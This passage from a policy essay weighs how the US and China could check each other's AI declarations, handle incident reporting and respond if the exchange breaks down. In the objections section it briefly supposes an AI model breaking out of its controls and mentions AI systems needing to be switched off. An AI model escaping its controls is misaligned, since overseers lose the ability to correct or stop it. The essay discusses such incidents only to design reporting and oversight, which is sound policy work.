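| 13. What this declaration leaves out | Systems of the intelligence agencies | Not checkable |

Six of the 13 lines can be checked now, and most of those repeat what a patient analyst could already find. The telephone number is the exception. A test call would confirm that somebody answers, but not that the person can get an AI system switched off.

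B can check lines 7 and 8 against A's other figures and its public list. If A says it approved 118 services, B should find 118 new entries on the list. The two lines add up to 170 applications, which is consistent if A also says it began the period with 30 open applications and received 140 more. A must then begin the next period with the 28 it sent back. These checks won't catch a careful liar, but a ministry that invents its figures has to keep them consistent for years. An auditor who could read a sample of A's files would find out much faster whether the figures are true.

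Line 9 covers the models that public registers miss. To confirm the number, B would need computing records from A's data centres or interviews with developers' staff.

B can sometimes disprove line 11 without any access, though it can't confirm it. If A reports only two serious incidents and B's own hospitals suffered a third, B knows the figure is wrong. A's engineers might not have noticed the third incident, so B should ask A about it before accusing A of hiding it.

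There are reasons to keep the three lines that nobody can check. A future defector or a new government could contradict the specific figure in line 10, and without line 13, B might assume that the list is complete. Some officials would still drop all three, and they are right that "11 approved, one refused" in line 10 looks precise and could be false. A sensible compromise is to print these lines on a separate sheet headed "not verified", so that nobody quotes them beside the approved services as if both were equally reliable.

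### Three objections

Critics could say that openness helps an enemy choose targets and copy technology. The former American officials whom Chow interviewed support new talks partly because the United States would learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that too, and may decide to disclose less. The specimen leaves out the details most useful to an attacker, such as data-centre addresses, model weights and test questions. Incident notices are more sensitive, because a full account of how a model broke out of its controls would also show others how to repeat the failure. A first notice could give only the effect, the time and the sender's response, and a later one could explain the technical cause once engineers have fixed the flaw.

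The complaint that democracies disclose more than they receive is partly right. The Pentagon publishes its procedure for approving autonomous weapons, and China has published no known equivalent. But because the procedure is already public, the United States would lose nothing by copying it into line 4, and would gain whatever China wrote there.

The two countries would be less equal in checking declarations than in making them. If an American declaration were false, a congressional committee, a newspaper or an unhappy engineer might expose it, and Beijing could read about it. Washington has no such help in China. American negotiators should therefore put the most effort into lines that can be checked without a free press, such as approved services, test calls and, if China ever agrees, audited files. They should also expect resistance from their own side, since the United States would have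 little to enter in line 8 and might look as if it regulated nothing.

The worry that an exchange of false declarations would create false confidence is harder to answer. Ministers like to announce progress, and a declaration that arrives on time looks like progress even if every military entry is untrue. To guard against this, each government could name officials who must read the rival's declaration, send at least a few questions every round, and report privately on which entries they believe. Intelligence agencies should also keep monitoring everything they monitored before the exchange began.

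### How failure would show

An exchange would probably weaken gradually before it collapsed. The first signs might be declarations that arrive late, repeat last year's wording or come from officials with no authority over AI. Answers to questions would get shorter. Repeated declarations of no incidents would be suspicious if newspapers were reporting serious ones in the same months.

The exchange would fail most clearly if B discovered an incident that A knew about but did not report. This may happen soon, because Bessent says Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks. If Washington next finds one of these models in an American network and Beijing has said nothing, it will have to decide whether Beijing didn't know, didn't think the incident qualified or had ordered the attack.

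It would help to choose the responses in advance, while relations are calm:

1. If a declaration contains an error, A may correct it within 60 days without penalty. Otherwise officials who find a mistake have a reason to hide it.
2. If A misses a deadline or ignores a question, B asks for a meeting and then publishes the fact.
3. If A misses two declarations in a row, B stops sending the matching confidential lines. It keeps publishing its rules and totals, which its own citizens use.
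4. If B can show that A lied, it stops relying on every line that it can't check for itself, and tells its allies why.
5. Whatever else happens, both sides keep answering the incident line.

The incident line needs some protection from other disputes between the two countries. The AI dialogue began inside the trade consultations, so a quarrel over tariffs could halt it, and the current trade truce expires in January 2027. It is mildly encouraging that both presidents still met in Shenzhen and talked about AI three days after the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the chip dispute unresolved after the meeting. Moving the incident line to duty officers who do not work on trade would make the next such dispute less likely to cut it off.
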